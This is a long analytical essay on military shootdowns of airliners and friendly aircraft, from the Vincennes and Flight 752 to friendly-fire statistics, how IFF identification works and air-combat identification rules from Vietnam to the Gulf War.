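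Fogarty wrote that no such mix-up had occurred, because 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. As worded, this doesn't answer Cox, whose account depends on 4474. According to Fogarty's own timeline, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds shortly before the launch and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Flight 655 was flying at about 380 knots, yet two of the crew later remembered a speed of 445 or 450. This fits Cox's account but doesn't prove that Rogers asked about the old number, because the ship's tapes did not record what he did at his console. *Machine Failing* treats the track-number explanation as possible.

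Commander David Carlson, captain of the Sides, was watching the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. He saw it climbing steadily and detected no fighter radar. He had his crew point a missile radar at it. A fighter pilot would probably have noticed this, but the aircraft did not react. Cox writes that Carlson concluded it was an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed Aegis gave Rogers a better picture than his own. Fogarty writes only that Carlson judged it not to be a threat, partly because of how far from the Sides it would pass. Two of Carlson's crew recognised it as a regular civilian flight and remembered telling an officer, who did not recall hearing them.

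Carlson's judgement shows that a crew with older equipment could read the situation correctly, but the Sides had an easier task because it was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not heading for it.

### If the machine was right

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. This is a serious objection to using the Vincennes as a warning against fast machines. If the crew erred despite having correct data from the computer, the case might even support more automation.

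The radar data were right, but the crew had trouble using them. The large displays that Rogers watched could not show altitude, and the smaller screens showed it only as a number, without indicating whether it was rising or falling. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued for an indicator that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He told *Machine Failing* that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. After the shootdown Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended considering such an indicator, and Fogarty asked the Navy to look for a way to make the IFF equipment follow its target. Fogarty also wanted live missile exercises to include drones that flew like airliners.

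A better display would still not have told Rogers what the aircraft was. Aegis measured its position and movement, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types. He argued that the crew's mistakes were not decisive, because without them Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield during a battle and was flying straight at him without answering. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, disagreed, at least about the mistaken report that the aircraft was descending, which he thought "may have been pivotal".

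A fully automatic Aegis would therefore have followed whatever rule its crew had set. If the rule had required an aircraft to be descending before the ship fired, the airliner would have survived. If the rule had treated every silent, approaching aircraft as hostile, the ship would have fired sooner, perhaps at the 20 miles where Rogers held back. The objection refutes the claim that a computer was to blame for the shootdown, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that removing the crew would have saved the passengers.

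It also doesn't change the role of haste. Fogarty found that the shortage of time "played a significant role", and he listed the Stark among the influences on Rogers's decision. Rogers had caused some of the shortage himself by choosing to chase the gunboats. How much longer he could have waited depends on which weapon he feared. Iran had missiles that some of its aircraft could launch from up to 13 miles, and the airliner was already closer than that. But according to Cox, the Navy had no intelligence that Iran had fitted such missiles to its F-14s. An F-14 with ordinary bombs would have had to come within two miles, which would have taken about 75 seconds from ten miles away at the airliner's speed. Rogers's own missiles would have needed some of that time to reach it, but reading an altitude twice takes only a few seconds.

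The Navy did not discipline anyone on the Vincennes, and Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour. An officer who compared Rogers's career with that of the Stark's captain could reasonably have decided that firing too early was the safer mistake.

### What the shootdown cost the United States

Such a shootdown can damage the position of the state that fired. In the American case, the clearest damage was to credibility. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its air corridor, and sending signals that identified it as an F-14. All of this was wrong. Some of it came from the ship, which had reported the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. Fogarty traced one crew member's memory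 of that figure to the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

Crowe had also said that the Vincennes was in international waters, but later admitted that it was not. Cox wrote in 2018 that the Iranians still believed the shootdown was deliberate, despite the corrections.

The other consequences were fairly small for a superpower. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, without admitting liability, and Iran dropped its case at the International Court of Justice. The UN Security Council expressed distress but did not condemn the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, President Reagan's spokesman blamed the accident on the war between Iran and Iraq.

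Arguably, the United States also gained from the shootdown. Two weeks later Iran accepted a UN ceasefire that it had resisted for a year, and its president, Ali Khamenei, cited the 290 deaths in his letter of acceptance. Some historians think Iran's leaders saw the shootdown as a sign that the United States was about to join the war on Iraq's side. If so, the mistake helped to end the war, as the US government wanted.

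The letter is weak evidence for this. Iraq had been winning on land since April, and Iran was exhausted. A government forced to stop fighting may find it less humiliating to blame a superpower than to admit that its neighbour is beating it. The shootdown probably made the decision easier, or at least easier to explain. But it could have this effect only if Iranians thought the Americans had meant it, and that belief damaged relations for decades. It would be a mistake to count the ceasefire as a benefit and leave out the resentment.

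### Ukraine International 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran's air defence crews then waited for a counterattack, while the authorities left civilian airspace open. A few hours later a Revolutionary Guard battery near Tehran fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board.

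In their final report in 2021, Iran's accident investigators traced the error to the battery's radar, which the crew had failed to realign with north after moving the battery. Its directions were wrong by 107 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from Tehran's main airport looked like something flying towards the city. The operator tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the permission his orders required. That rule would have protected the airliner even though his data, unlike the data that people misread on the Vincennes, was wrong.

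Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. But nothing was attacking him, so the deadline existed only because he had misidentified the aircraft. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had faced the same kind of false deadline.

Iran denied the shootdown for three days and then admitted it. Huge crowds had just mourned Soleimani, but after the admission students in Tehran demanded that their leaders resign. The government later offered $150,000 for each victim. A Canadian court awarded 107 million Canadian dollars to the families of six victims, and in 2023 Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice. A Canadian government forensic team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, but held senior Iranian officials responsible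 for the conditions that led to it.

The phrase "strategic self-harm" fits this case best. The American counterattack never came, so the battery protected nobody. The government lost much of the sympathy that Soleimani's death had brought it, but the protests did not topple it. Some of the damage came from the three days of denial, which had nothing to do with how fast the operator fired.

### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

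On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijani airliner was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian air defences were firing at Ukrainian drones. An explosion outside the aircraft damaged it, and it crossed the Caspian Sea before crashing near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Kazakhstan's preliminary report attributed holes in the aircraft to metal objects from outside, but did not identify a weapon.

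President Vladimir Putin apologised within three days for an incident in Russian airspace without saying that Russia had fired. He acknowledged Russia's role only in October 2025, when he told Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft. He mentioned both the drones and the technical faults in the air defence system, but did not explain how long the air defence crew had to decide, or whether they mistook the airliner for a drone or fired at a real drone nearby. Without these details, the case is poor evidence about automation, though it shows how dangerous it is to mix airliners with active air defences.

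Aliyev publicly accused Russia of a cover-up, and the national airline suspended flights to several Russian cities. Relations worsened during 2025, partly over other disputes, but then recovered. Петрова (2026), in *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL*, reported in April that the two foreign ministries had settled the matter and agreed on compensation. In June a Russian deputy foreign minister, Mikhail Galuzin, said that the two countries had resolved all the issues (Azernews, *Azerbaijan, Russia resolve all issues related to AZAL plane crash, official says*, 2026). Russia had lost about 16 months of goodwill from a neighbour, which matters but is hardly a strategic defeat.

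### Sanctions and closed airspace

None of these three shootdowns brought broad sanctions on the state that fired. The United States imposed new sanctions on Iran in the week Flight 752 was shot down, but in response to the missile attack on American bases. The strongest example of a shootdown leading to sanctions is Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Russian-made missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. Within two weeks, the European Union agreed on economic sanctions against Russia that its members had been reluctant to adopt. Russia was already backing an armed uprising in Ukraine, so the shootdown hastened sanctions that also had other causes. The political consequences of killing airline passengers seem to depend heavily on which countries the victims came from and what other grievances their governments have against the state responsible.

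A state can avoid most of this danger by grounding civilian flights whenever its air defences are on alert. Neither Iran nor Russia did so in time. But closing the sky is expensive too, and an enemy can exploit this. Heute's *Wird komplett gefährlich* (2026) reported that in September 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky warned airlines that Ukrainian drone attacks were making Russian airspace dangerous, and that Putin called this state terrorism. An airline has to take such a warning more seriously the less it trusts Russian crews to tell its aircraft from a drone.

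## How often forces hit their own aircraft, and why identification fails

Military aircraft, unlike airliners, carry radios built to give a missile battery a secret coded answer, but their own side still sometimes shoots them down. It is hard to say how often this happens, because armies long kept poor records of friendly fire and most counts are about soldiers on the ground.

### Counting friendly fire

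In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 per cent, and accounted for 72 of the 467 wounded. Deseret News' *Friendly fire killed 35 of 148 Americans in Gulf* reported that these figures were far higher than any the military had acknowledged before. Investigators had unusually good physical evidence because American tanks fired depleted uranium shells, which Iraq's forces did not have and which leave a detectable trace on whatever they hit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans*, some of the wrecked American vehicles had also been hit by less effective Iraqi rounds, so without the uranium traces investigators might have blamed Iraq.

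The 1991 share looked extraordinary because military writers usually put friendly fire at about 2 per cent of casualties. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* cites a 1982 study for this figure, in which Army officer Charles Shrader collected 269 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. Such a collection can include only incidents that somebody recognised and recorded. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for Congress, used surveys of casualties instead, and every survey gave a much higher share.

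The table below compares those surveys with figures for the 2003 invasion of Iraq from two British defence researchers, Gadsden and Outteridge (2006). They attribute 6 of 33 British deaths and 19 of 139 American deaths to friendly fire. Their totals include deaths from accidents and natural causes, which the 1991 figure leaves out, so the table counts only combat deaths.

| Campaign | How the count was made | Share due to friendly fire |
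|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | A battalion doctor examined casualties and interviewed soldiers | 13% of deaths, 14% of wounded |
| Bougainville, 1944 | Survey of all casualties in two divisions | 15% of deaths, 11% of wounded |
| Bougainville, last month only | Autopsies on 91 of the dead | 24% of deaths |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | Wounds from four weapons that almost certainly only the American side had | At least 11% of casualties |
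| Gulf War, 1991 | Pentagon investigation, with uranium traces | 24% of deaths, 15% of wounded |
| Iraq, 2003, American forces | Official causes of death | 17% of combat deaths (19 of 109) |
| Iraq, 2003, British forces | Official causes of death | 43% of combat deaths (6 of 14) |

The Vietnam figure is a minimum because it leaves out every other weapon the Americans used. The two Bougainville rows suggest that closer examination finds more friendly fire, although the autopsies also covered a shorter period.

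Official audits have added only limited evidence. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence combat identification* told the British Parliament in 2002 that friendly fire causes between 10 and 15 per cent of casualties, but it took this range from American historical research, so it does not independently confirm those figures. The auditors also cited British army exercises in which about 12 per cent of ground engagements could have involved friendly fire. By 2007 the ministry had a database of incidents, but the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* found that the ministry had done only limited analysis of them.

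### Why a high share need not mean more mistakes

Friendly fire's share of combat deaths depends on how many people the enemy kills and how many mistakes a force makes. In 1991, 113 Americans died in combat from causes other than friendly fire. If Iraq's army had been ten times as deadly and the Americans had made the same mistakes, friendly fire would have caused 35 of 1,165 deaths, or 3 per cent. The British share for 2003 is so high mainly because the enemy killed only eight people. The two men in the Tornado make up a third of the British friendly-fire deaths.

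The Center for Army Lessons Learned preferred to measure friendly fire as a share of all the casualties American forces inflicted, friend or enemy. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions an estimate of 20,000 or more Iraqi dead, which would make the 35 friendly-fire deaths less than 0.2 per cent of the total. The Office thought this measure suited a war between equals, where relative losses help to decide who wins. When victory is not in much doubt and the question is how many lives will be lost, friendly fire's share of one's own casualties is more useful.

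Syms (2008), in *Friendly fire, historical analysis, and why database size counts*, used a third measure, which does not count casualties. He worked at the British defence ministry's laboratory, which had catalogued about 2,600 historical incidents. For three recent wars, he divided the number of British incidents by the number of unit-days (one battalion-sized unit in the field for one day). The Falklands War of 1982 had 20 incidents in 242 unit-days, or 0.08 per unit-day. The 1991 war had 20 in 87 (0.23), and Iraq in 2003 had 46 in 637 (0.07). A sample from one division in Normandy in 1944 had a rate of about 0.1.

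Syms calls these rates broadly similar and concludes that human error under stress matters more than technology. Three of the four do seem similar, but the 1991 rate is about three times the others, which is hard to explain by chance. He attributes the difference partly to tempo, since the 1991 campaign was "short and sharp". This is some evidence that a faster campaign brings more friendly fire per day. But units in a short, intense war also shoot more per day, and the total was 20 incidents, the same as in the slower Falklands campaign. On these numbers, Britain's faster war did not obviously produce more mistakes overall.

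### Aircraft as victims

None of these measures separately counts attacks on a force's own aircraft. Half of the 20th-century incidents in the British catalogue were between land forces, and in 19 per cent aircraft attacked people on the ground. Syms gives no separate figure for aircraft that their own side shot at. The known losses come in clusters, so an average would mean little.

The worst cluster of losses in the Office of Technology Assessment's history of friendly fire came on 11 July 1943, when 144 transport aircraft carried American paratroops to Sicily. Commanders had warned the ships and troops below to expect them. But German bombers had attacked the beachhead a few hours earlier, and once one machine-gunner opened fire, the others joined in. They shot down 23 of the transports, damaged 37 and killed 141 men.

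In 1991, by contrast, US forces lost no aircraft to friendly fire. They controlled the sky so completely that commanders could impose very strict rules, including a ban on Patriot crews firing at aircraft for the whole war. Friendly pilots strayed into the Army's defended areas many times unharmed. As a result of the ban, Patriot contributed almost nothing to the defence against aircraft, but the Iraqi air force was too weak for this to matter. The ban would have done far more damage against an enemy who could still bomb.

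Fear of hitting friendly aircraft can keep a force from using its weapons. During the 1999 Kosovo campaign, British crews could fire their Rapier anti-aircraft missiles only in self-defence because they might have shot down allied aircraft. According to Public Finance's *How friendly fire puts weapons out of action* (2002), the defence ministry estimated that Rapier worked at 25 per cent of its capability. Reliable identification would have restored most of the other 75 per cent without more accidents.

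### How IFF works

After a radar detects an object, an antenna pointing the same way sends an IFF query at 1,030 megahertz. In the simplest modes, the query is a pair of pulses, and the gap between them, a few millionths of a second, indicates which kind of reply the aircraft's transponder should send. The transponder replies at 1,090 megahertz with one of 4,096 code numbers. Equipment on the ship or at the battery then matches the reply to the direction of the radar beam and displays it beside the right blip. Airliners use the same frequencies, and one of the same modes, for air traffic control.

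Those modes are not secret, so an enemy could copy a friendly answer or send the question to make aircraft reveal where they are. Mode 4, which American forces relied on for decades, uses encryption to prevent both. Its question has four timing pulses followed by up to 32 pulses of encrypted data. The transponder uses a matching secret key to check that a friendly set sent the question, and it ignores any question that fails the check. It answers a valid question with three pulses, sent after one of 16 possible delays. The set that sent the question accepts the answer only if the delay is correct. An enemy who guessed would be right one time in 16, so several correct answers in a row are much better evidence than one.

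The Office of Technology Assessment reported that an enemy could record a valid Mode 4 query and replay it until the keys changed, and that the signals were fairly easy to jam. The Pentagon had been developing a successor, the Mark XV, that would have changed its codes as often as once a second and spread each pulse over a wide band of frequencies, making it harder to intercept or jam. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 1990 as too complex and expensive. Mode 5, the NATO standard that replaced Mode 4, uses both ideas. StrategyPage (2013) reported that the upgrade also allowed a manufacturer to test a version in which aircraft query ground vehicles.

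### Why silence proves nothing

Mode 5 makes a correct reply more trustworthy, but it does little to explain a missing one. The transponder may have broken, as the Tornado's did, or its keys may be wrong or out of date. The pilot may also have switched it off. Several pilots who flew in Vietnam told the Office of Technology Assessment that they did so on entering enemy airspace, because they feared that replying to an interrogation from either side would reveal their position. In crowded airspace, a transponder can receive hundreds of interrogations a second and fail to reply to a critical one.

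The aircraft may also belong to someone who never had the equipment. Airliners and neutral countries' air forces have no military keys. Few allies used the full American system in 1993, and GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (2001), an audit for Congress, still described a range of equipment that had historically not worked well together. Finally, the aircraft may have replied correctly, but the ship or battery that queried it failed to receive or display the reply.

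Even a rare fault matters when most aircraft are friendly. Suppose 1,000 aircraft approach a ship, of which 990 are friendly and 10 hostile, and the identification exchange fails for 2 per cent of the friendly ones. The crew will get no answer from about 20 friendly aircraft and all 10 hostile ones, so about two out of every three silent aircraft are friendly.

How a crew should treat an aircraft that doesn't identify itself depends on what they are defending. Fighter pilots protecting a large area can treat it as possibly friendly, because an enemy would still have to get past other defences. An aircraft carrier is a single, very valuable target, and one attacker who gets through may disable it. The US Navy's wartime rule, as the Office of Technology Assessment described it, was therefore to treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least harmless.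 The rule is reasonable, but it means the carrier's own pilots risk being shot down if their IFF fails as they return.

Some radars can identify an aircraft without its cooperation, because the spinning blades of each type of jet engine alter the radar echo in a characteristic way. But the echo doesn't show who owns the aircraft, and in 1991 Iraq and France were flying the same French-made aircraft.

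Knowing where one's own forces are can make up for poor IFF. In one computer simulation of land combat, friendly fire disappeared when forces had either perfect knowledge of where friendly units were or perfect identification. Real forces have neither, but a fault in one system is less dangerous if the other works.

### USS Gettysburg

Both systems had problems aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg on the night of 22 December 2024. The ship was in the Red Sea, defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking shipping there. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The cruiser's crew mistook an F/A-18 that was coming in to land on the carrier for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Gettysburg also launched a missile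 at a second F/A-18, about a minute behind the first. Its pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind him.

The ships were in real danger. The strike group had first attacked Houthi targets hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected.

The ship's IFF had been failing on and off during the deployment. It sometimes displayed old replies, failed to show Mode 5 replies, or failed to match replies to tracks on the network that ships use to pool their radar data. Link 16, the data link that friendly ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A radar aircraft overhead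 was also having problems with its radar.

The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working, and this probably did more harm than the fault itself. A crew who trust their IFF will count a missing reply against the aircraft, when they could disregard it and look for other evidence if they knew the system was down. They may also count a second missing reply as further evidence, although one fault on the ship can block the replies of every friendly aircraft in range. The second jet's missing reply was therefore no new evidence of a second missile, just as two Patriot radars with the same weakness cannot be used to confirm each other. In principle, a computer could be programmed to detect such a fault from several missing replies, because it would be odd for several transponders to fail on the same night.

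The crew also had little practice with the ships and aircraft around them. The Gettysburg was in charge of the strike group's air defence but had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's attack. The carrier and the cruiser gave pilots conflicting information, and people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The investigators held the captain responsible and found his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", but added that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

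U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a crew who did not challenge each other's mistakes forcefully enough. This public summary leaves out the faulty equipment. But according to TWZ, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident, and an officer told reporters that the IFF problem had affected ships "across the board", not just the cruiser.

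In 1988, the crew of the Vincennes misread the altitude, which Aegis had correct. On the Gettysburg some of the information was missing, so this case is a weaker argument for fixing such errors by removing the crew. A fully automatic ship would have had the same gaps in its data. Whether it fired would have depended on whether its designers had foreseen that its IFF might fail without warning.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

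The largest recent loss of this kind was three American F-15s, shot down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 during the war with Iran. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, Ryan summarises reporting that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, and that a ground-based missile battery was no longer considered the most likely cause. The reporting relied on unnamed people familiar with the preliminary findings, and officials had not confirmed it when he wrote.

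If that account is correct, a pilot made the mistake. Iran's long-range attack drones are mostly slow, propeller-driven aircraft, so a fighter pilot hunting them can often fly closer to look, although other dangers may prevent this. The investigators will have to determine what this pilot thought he was shooting at.

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, following several Iranian drone and missile launches at commercial ships and American forces. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Two days later US Central Command said the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). Central Command called its assessment preliminary, and it was still unclear whether anything had hit the F-16. D'Urso (2026), in *"Incorrect Targeting" Brought Down the F-16 in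 the Strait of Hormuz*, cites reports that the other aircraft was also a fighter and notes that the Pentagon had avoided the usual term "friendly fire".

No source so far attributes either incident to an autonomous weapon. New Lines Magazine used the losses over Kuwait to warn about AI, but the reporting suggests a human pilot was responsible. The same is probably true of the F-16. If the investigations confirm this, supporters of automation can fairly reply that human pilots also shoot down friendly aircraft, and that critics must compare a machine's false engagements with the pilots' record.

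## Visual identification rules in air combat, from Vietnam to the Gulf War

Over North Vietnam, American fighter pilots usually had to see an aircraft before firing at it, although their missiles could hit targets well beyond sight. Over Iraq in 1991, they often fired at aircraft they had never seen. Comparing the two wars gives some idea of the disadvantages of requiring visual identification, and of what a force needs before it can safely relax that requirement.

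### Why pilots had to look first

The F-4 Phantom, the main American fighter over Vietnam, carried the radar-guided Sparrow missile. Stillion (2015) explains in *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* that designers in the 1950s expected pilots to use such missiles against Soviet bombers flying high towards American cities or fleets. Controllers would know where the friendly aircraft were, so a pilot could safely fire at a radar blip ten nautical miles (about 19 kilometres) away. Over North Vietnam, friendly and enemy aircraft mixed at lower altitudes, often outside the coverage of American radars on land and at sea. On a given day, a few MiGs, North Vietnam's Soviet-built fighters, might be flying among hundreds of American aircraft. The transponders that identified friendly aircraft failed so often in the 1960s that an aircraft that didn't reply was still probably American.

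Commanders required visual identification at some times and places, and crews often insisted on it themselves. *The Shootdown of Trigger Four*, by Anderegg and Harmer, reports that crews realised firing a Sparrow missile beyond visual range was often more dangerous to other Americans than to the enemy.

Nobody knows how many Americans this caution saved. The most detailed records come from Project Red Baron, a Pentagon study whose staff interviewed the crews. But its first volume, the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Air-to-Air Encounters in Southeast Asia* (1967), notes that fighters often had to intercept radar contacts that turned out to be friendly, and that crews did not report these encounters or those in which they first called out an aircraft as enemy and then recognised it as friendly. Under a looser rule, crews would probably have shot down some of these aircraft. The records therefore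 cover the fights in which the rule hindered crews but omit most of the encounters in which it helped.

Crews could also misjudge what they saw. Fino (2010), in *All the Missiles Work*, describes a fight near Hanoi on 14 May 1967 in which Captain James Craig mistook two silver aircraft below him for MiGs. Halfway through the turn to attack, he recognised them as the American F-105 bombers he was escorting. He had not yet fired, so he lost only a few seconds.

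### What the rule cost

The most obvious disadvantage of requiring visual identification was the lost time. In *Against the MiGs in Vietnam*, General William Momyer, who commanded the Seventh Air Force from 1966 to 1968, complains that "we forfeited our initial advantage" of detecting a MiG 30 to 35 miles away. Stillion estimates that a pilot who hasn't been told where to look is unlikely to spot a fighter until it is about two nautical miles away. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each flying at 500 knots, take 108 seconds to cover 30 nautical miles but only about seven to cover the last two. The F-4 was also easier to see than most fighters because its engines left black smoke. A former F-4 pilot told Fino that he had sometimes spotted other F-4s by their smoke from 15 or 20 miles away.

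American pilots who got close enough to identify a plane by eye often gave up the first shot and entered the kind of turning fight that suited the smaller, more agile MiGs. Getting close also made their missiles less likely to hit. *Against the MiGs in Vietnam* quotes an Air Force report that on several occasions crews were no longer in a position from which their missiles would work by the time they had identified a MiG. Craig had this trouble once he found the real MiGs. One turned hard towards him and was almost too close to hit, so he fired a Sparrow without a radar lock. Its motor never started. He fired a second Sparrow from a mile behind another MiG, apparently with a good lock, but it also fell to the ground.

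Craig's second shot suggests that the missiles were unreliable even when the crew did everything right, and the Navy's figures support this. The Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969) found about one kill for every ten attempts to fire. It also broke the Sparrow's combat performance into stages. The aircraft's missile control system and the missile both worked 34 per cent of the time, the motor fired 75 per cent of the time, the crew did their part correctly 68 per cent, and the fuse worked 74 per cent. Multiplied together, these give a 13 per cent chance of success, compared with 57 per cent in tests of newly built missiles.

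In those tests the crews scored 99 per cent. If they had done as well in combat, the Sparrow's chance of success would have risen only from 13 to about 19 per cent. So even if the visual rule had caused all of the crews' mistakes, it would explain only a small part of the missile's poor record. Close combat may also have made the electronics fail more often, but these figures don't measure that. The review found many other causes, including poor maintenance, too little training, and a computer designed for attacking high-flying bombers.

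Crews did sometimes fire without seeing the target. Higby (2005), in *Promise and Reality*, counts 61 radar missiles fired beyond visual range in the whole war. They produced two kills, with a slight possibility that one was an American F-4. The other 536 radar missiles, fired within sight, produced 54 kills, a rate of 10 per cent compared with 3 per cent beyond visual range. With so few long-range shots, the difference could be chance, but the low long-range kill rate undermines the idea that the rule prevented many American victories, since most additional long-range shots would have missed.

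Higby accepts that a missile that misses can still force an enemy pilot onto the defensive and set up an easier second shot. Stillion thinks the F-4's ability to fire from a distance influenced North Vietnamese tactics and made the MiGs less effective, even though crews rarely used it.

Hankins's *The Phantom Menace* (2013) reports that by the end of the first bombing campaign in 1968, F-4s were shooting down barely more than one MiG for each F-4 lost to MiGs. The Red Baron researchers gave explanations for this unrelated to identification. Torch's *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report* says that crews had so many kinds of mission that they seldom mastered air combat, and that they had little practice against small, agile opponents. It also says that crews who were shot down had rarely seen the aircraft that attacked them. This is good evidence for the value of firing first, since the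 MiG pilots had evidently fired before their victims could respond.

### Combat Tree

American IFF could prove that an aircraft was friendly, but pilots who wanted to fire from a distance needed proof that it was hostile. They got it from the MiGs' own transponders. Israel had recovered some of these from MiGs it shot down in 1967, and the US Air Force used them to develop a device called Combat Tree. By 1971, it had fitted the device to some F-4s. When North Vietnamese controllers queried a MiG's transponder to locate it, Combat Tree could pick up the reply. It could also send the query itself to trigger a reply. Stillion writes that a crew could identify a MiG from up to 60 nautical miles, three times as far as the F-4's radar could detect one.

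Commanders could then relax the rule for some flights. On 10 May 1972, according to an article on Magzter, Major Robert Lodge and his weapons officer had Combat Tree in their F-4 and permission to fire without visual identification. Radar controllers could also identify enemy aircraft. This Day in Aviation quotes a Captain Howman, whose F-4 crew shot down a MiG in January 1973. The Navy radar ship Red Crown reported that the MiG had taken off from Phuc Yen, guided Howman towards it and cleared him to fire when he was 16 miles away, before he first saw its exhaust flame at 10 miles.

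Neither method ruled out the presence of an American aircraft in the same area. Anderegg and Harmer explain that even with Combat Tree, a crew had to be certain that no friendly aircraft were in front of them. They say this was hard because Navy and Air Force fighters arrived from different directions on different radio frequencies, and groups of aircraft lost each other in bad weather.

The North Vietnamese may also have adapted. According to a post on an aviation forum, *QRC 248 and Combat Tree AN APX 81*, some American crews gave away their new detection range by reading it out over the radio, and MiG pilots soon began switching their transponders on only at critical moments. A forum post is weak evidence, but the response would have made sense. It would also have made it harder for controllers on the ground to follow their own aircraft.

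Higby's table lists two kills beyond visual range, both from the 28 shots taken after 1971. The 33 earlier shots produced none, but two kills are too few to establish that Combat Tree made the difference. HistoryNet's *Day of Duels Operation Linebacker* points out that by 1972 some F-4s also had a built-in gun, and both services had been teaching their pilots how to fight MiGs.

### The rules of 1991

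In the Gulf War, coalition pilots could attack any aircraft that the crew of an E-3 declared hostile. The E-3, often called AWACS, is a large radar aircraft that carries 13 to 19 controllers and other specialists. Without that declaration, a pilot needed two independent sources of identification. Stillion says that only the F-15C could supply both by itself, because it had an IFF (identification friend or foe) interrogator and a radar that could recognise engine types. Higby describes stricter rules, under which only F-15Cs could fire beyond visual range.

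Pilots needed a second source because friendly aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi ones. On the first day, coalition aircraft flew more than 1,300 combat missions into Iraqi airspace, while Iraq flew just over 100 fighter sorties. If 5 per cent of the coalition's transponders had failed, at least 65 friendly aircraft would have given no reply, and more than a third of all unidentified aircraft would have been friendly. If a second test also mistook friendly aircraft for enemies 5 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, only about three of the 1,300 would have failed both. A broken transponder doesn't change the shape of an engine, so the two tests on the F-15C were close to independent.

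The E-3 crews had even better evidence. From their orbits over Saudi Arabia and Turkey, they could detect aircraft on their take-off runs at about three-quarters of Iraq's air bases, and they treated those aircraft as hostile from then on. The crew of the Vincennes had reasoned similarly about an aircraft from an airfield shared by the military and airliners, but over Iraq in January 1991 there was hardly any civilian traffic to confuse with the enemy.

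In the Gulf War, coalition pilots shot down 33 Iraqi aeroplanes, not counting helicopters, and lost one F/A-18, to a missile that an Iraqi pilot fired from beyond visual range. In 27 of the 33 engagements, an AWACS crew identified the target before the fighters' own radars detected it. The target was then more than 70 nautical miles from the fighters on average, while pilots in the long-range fights launched their missiles at about 10 nautical miles. Identification therefore hardly slowed the attack, because an AWACS crew had usually finished it before the pilot was close enough to fire.

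Early warning could make up for a slower aircraft. On the first day of the Gulf War, a Navy radar crew warned Lieutenant Commander Mark Fox that two MiGs were approaching at supersonic speed and were 15 nautical miles, or 45 seconds, away. Fox and another pilot, flying F/A-18s loaded with bombs, shot down both MiGs within 20 seconds.

Stillion counts 16 of the 33 engagements as beyond visual range. Higby thinks the number of such kills could be as low as five, because the Air Force's official survey of the war is vague about whether the missiles that pilots fired from a distance were the ones that hit. No coalition aircraft shot down another. That is a good record in such crowded skies, but it rests on few engagements. Even if each long-range kill had carried a one-in-ten risk of being a friendly aircraft, there would have been about an 18 per cent chance that none of the 16 was.

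### How much of the improvement came from identification

Stillion's missile-hit figures show how much else had changed. His 1991 figures cover only the Air Force and exclude about 30 Sidewinders that F-16 pilots launched by accident.

| Missile | 1965–68 | 1972–73 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, radar-guided | 27 of 340 (8%) | 29 of 272 (11%) | 34 of 67 (51%) |
| Sidewinder, heat-seeking | 29 of 187 (16%) | 52 of 267 (19%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |

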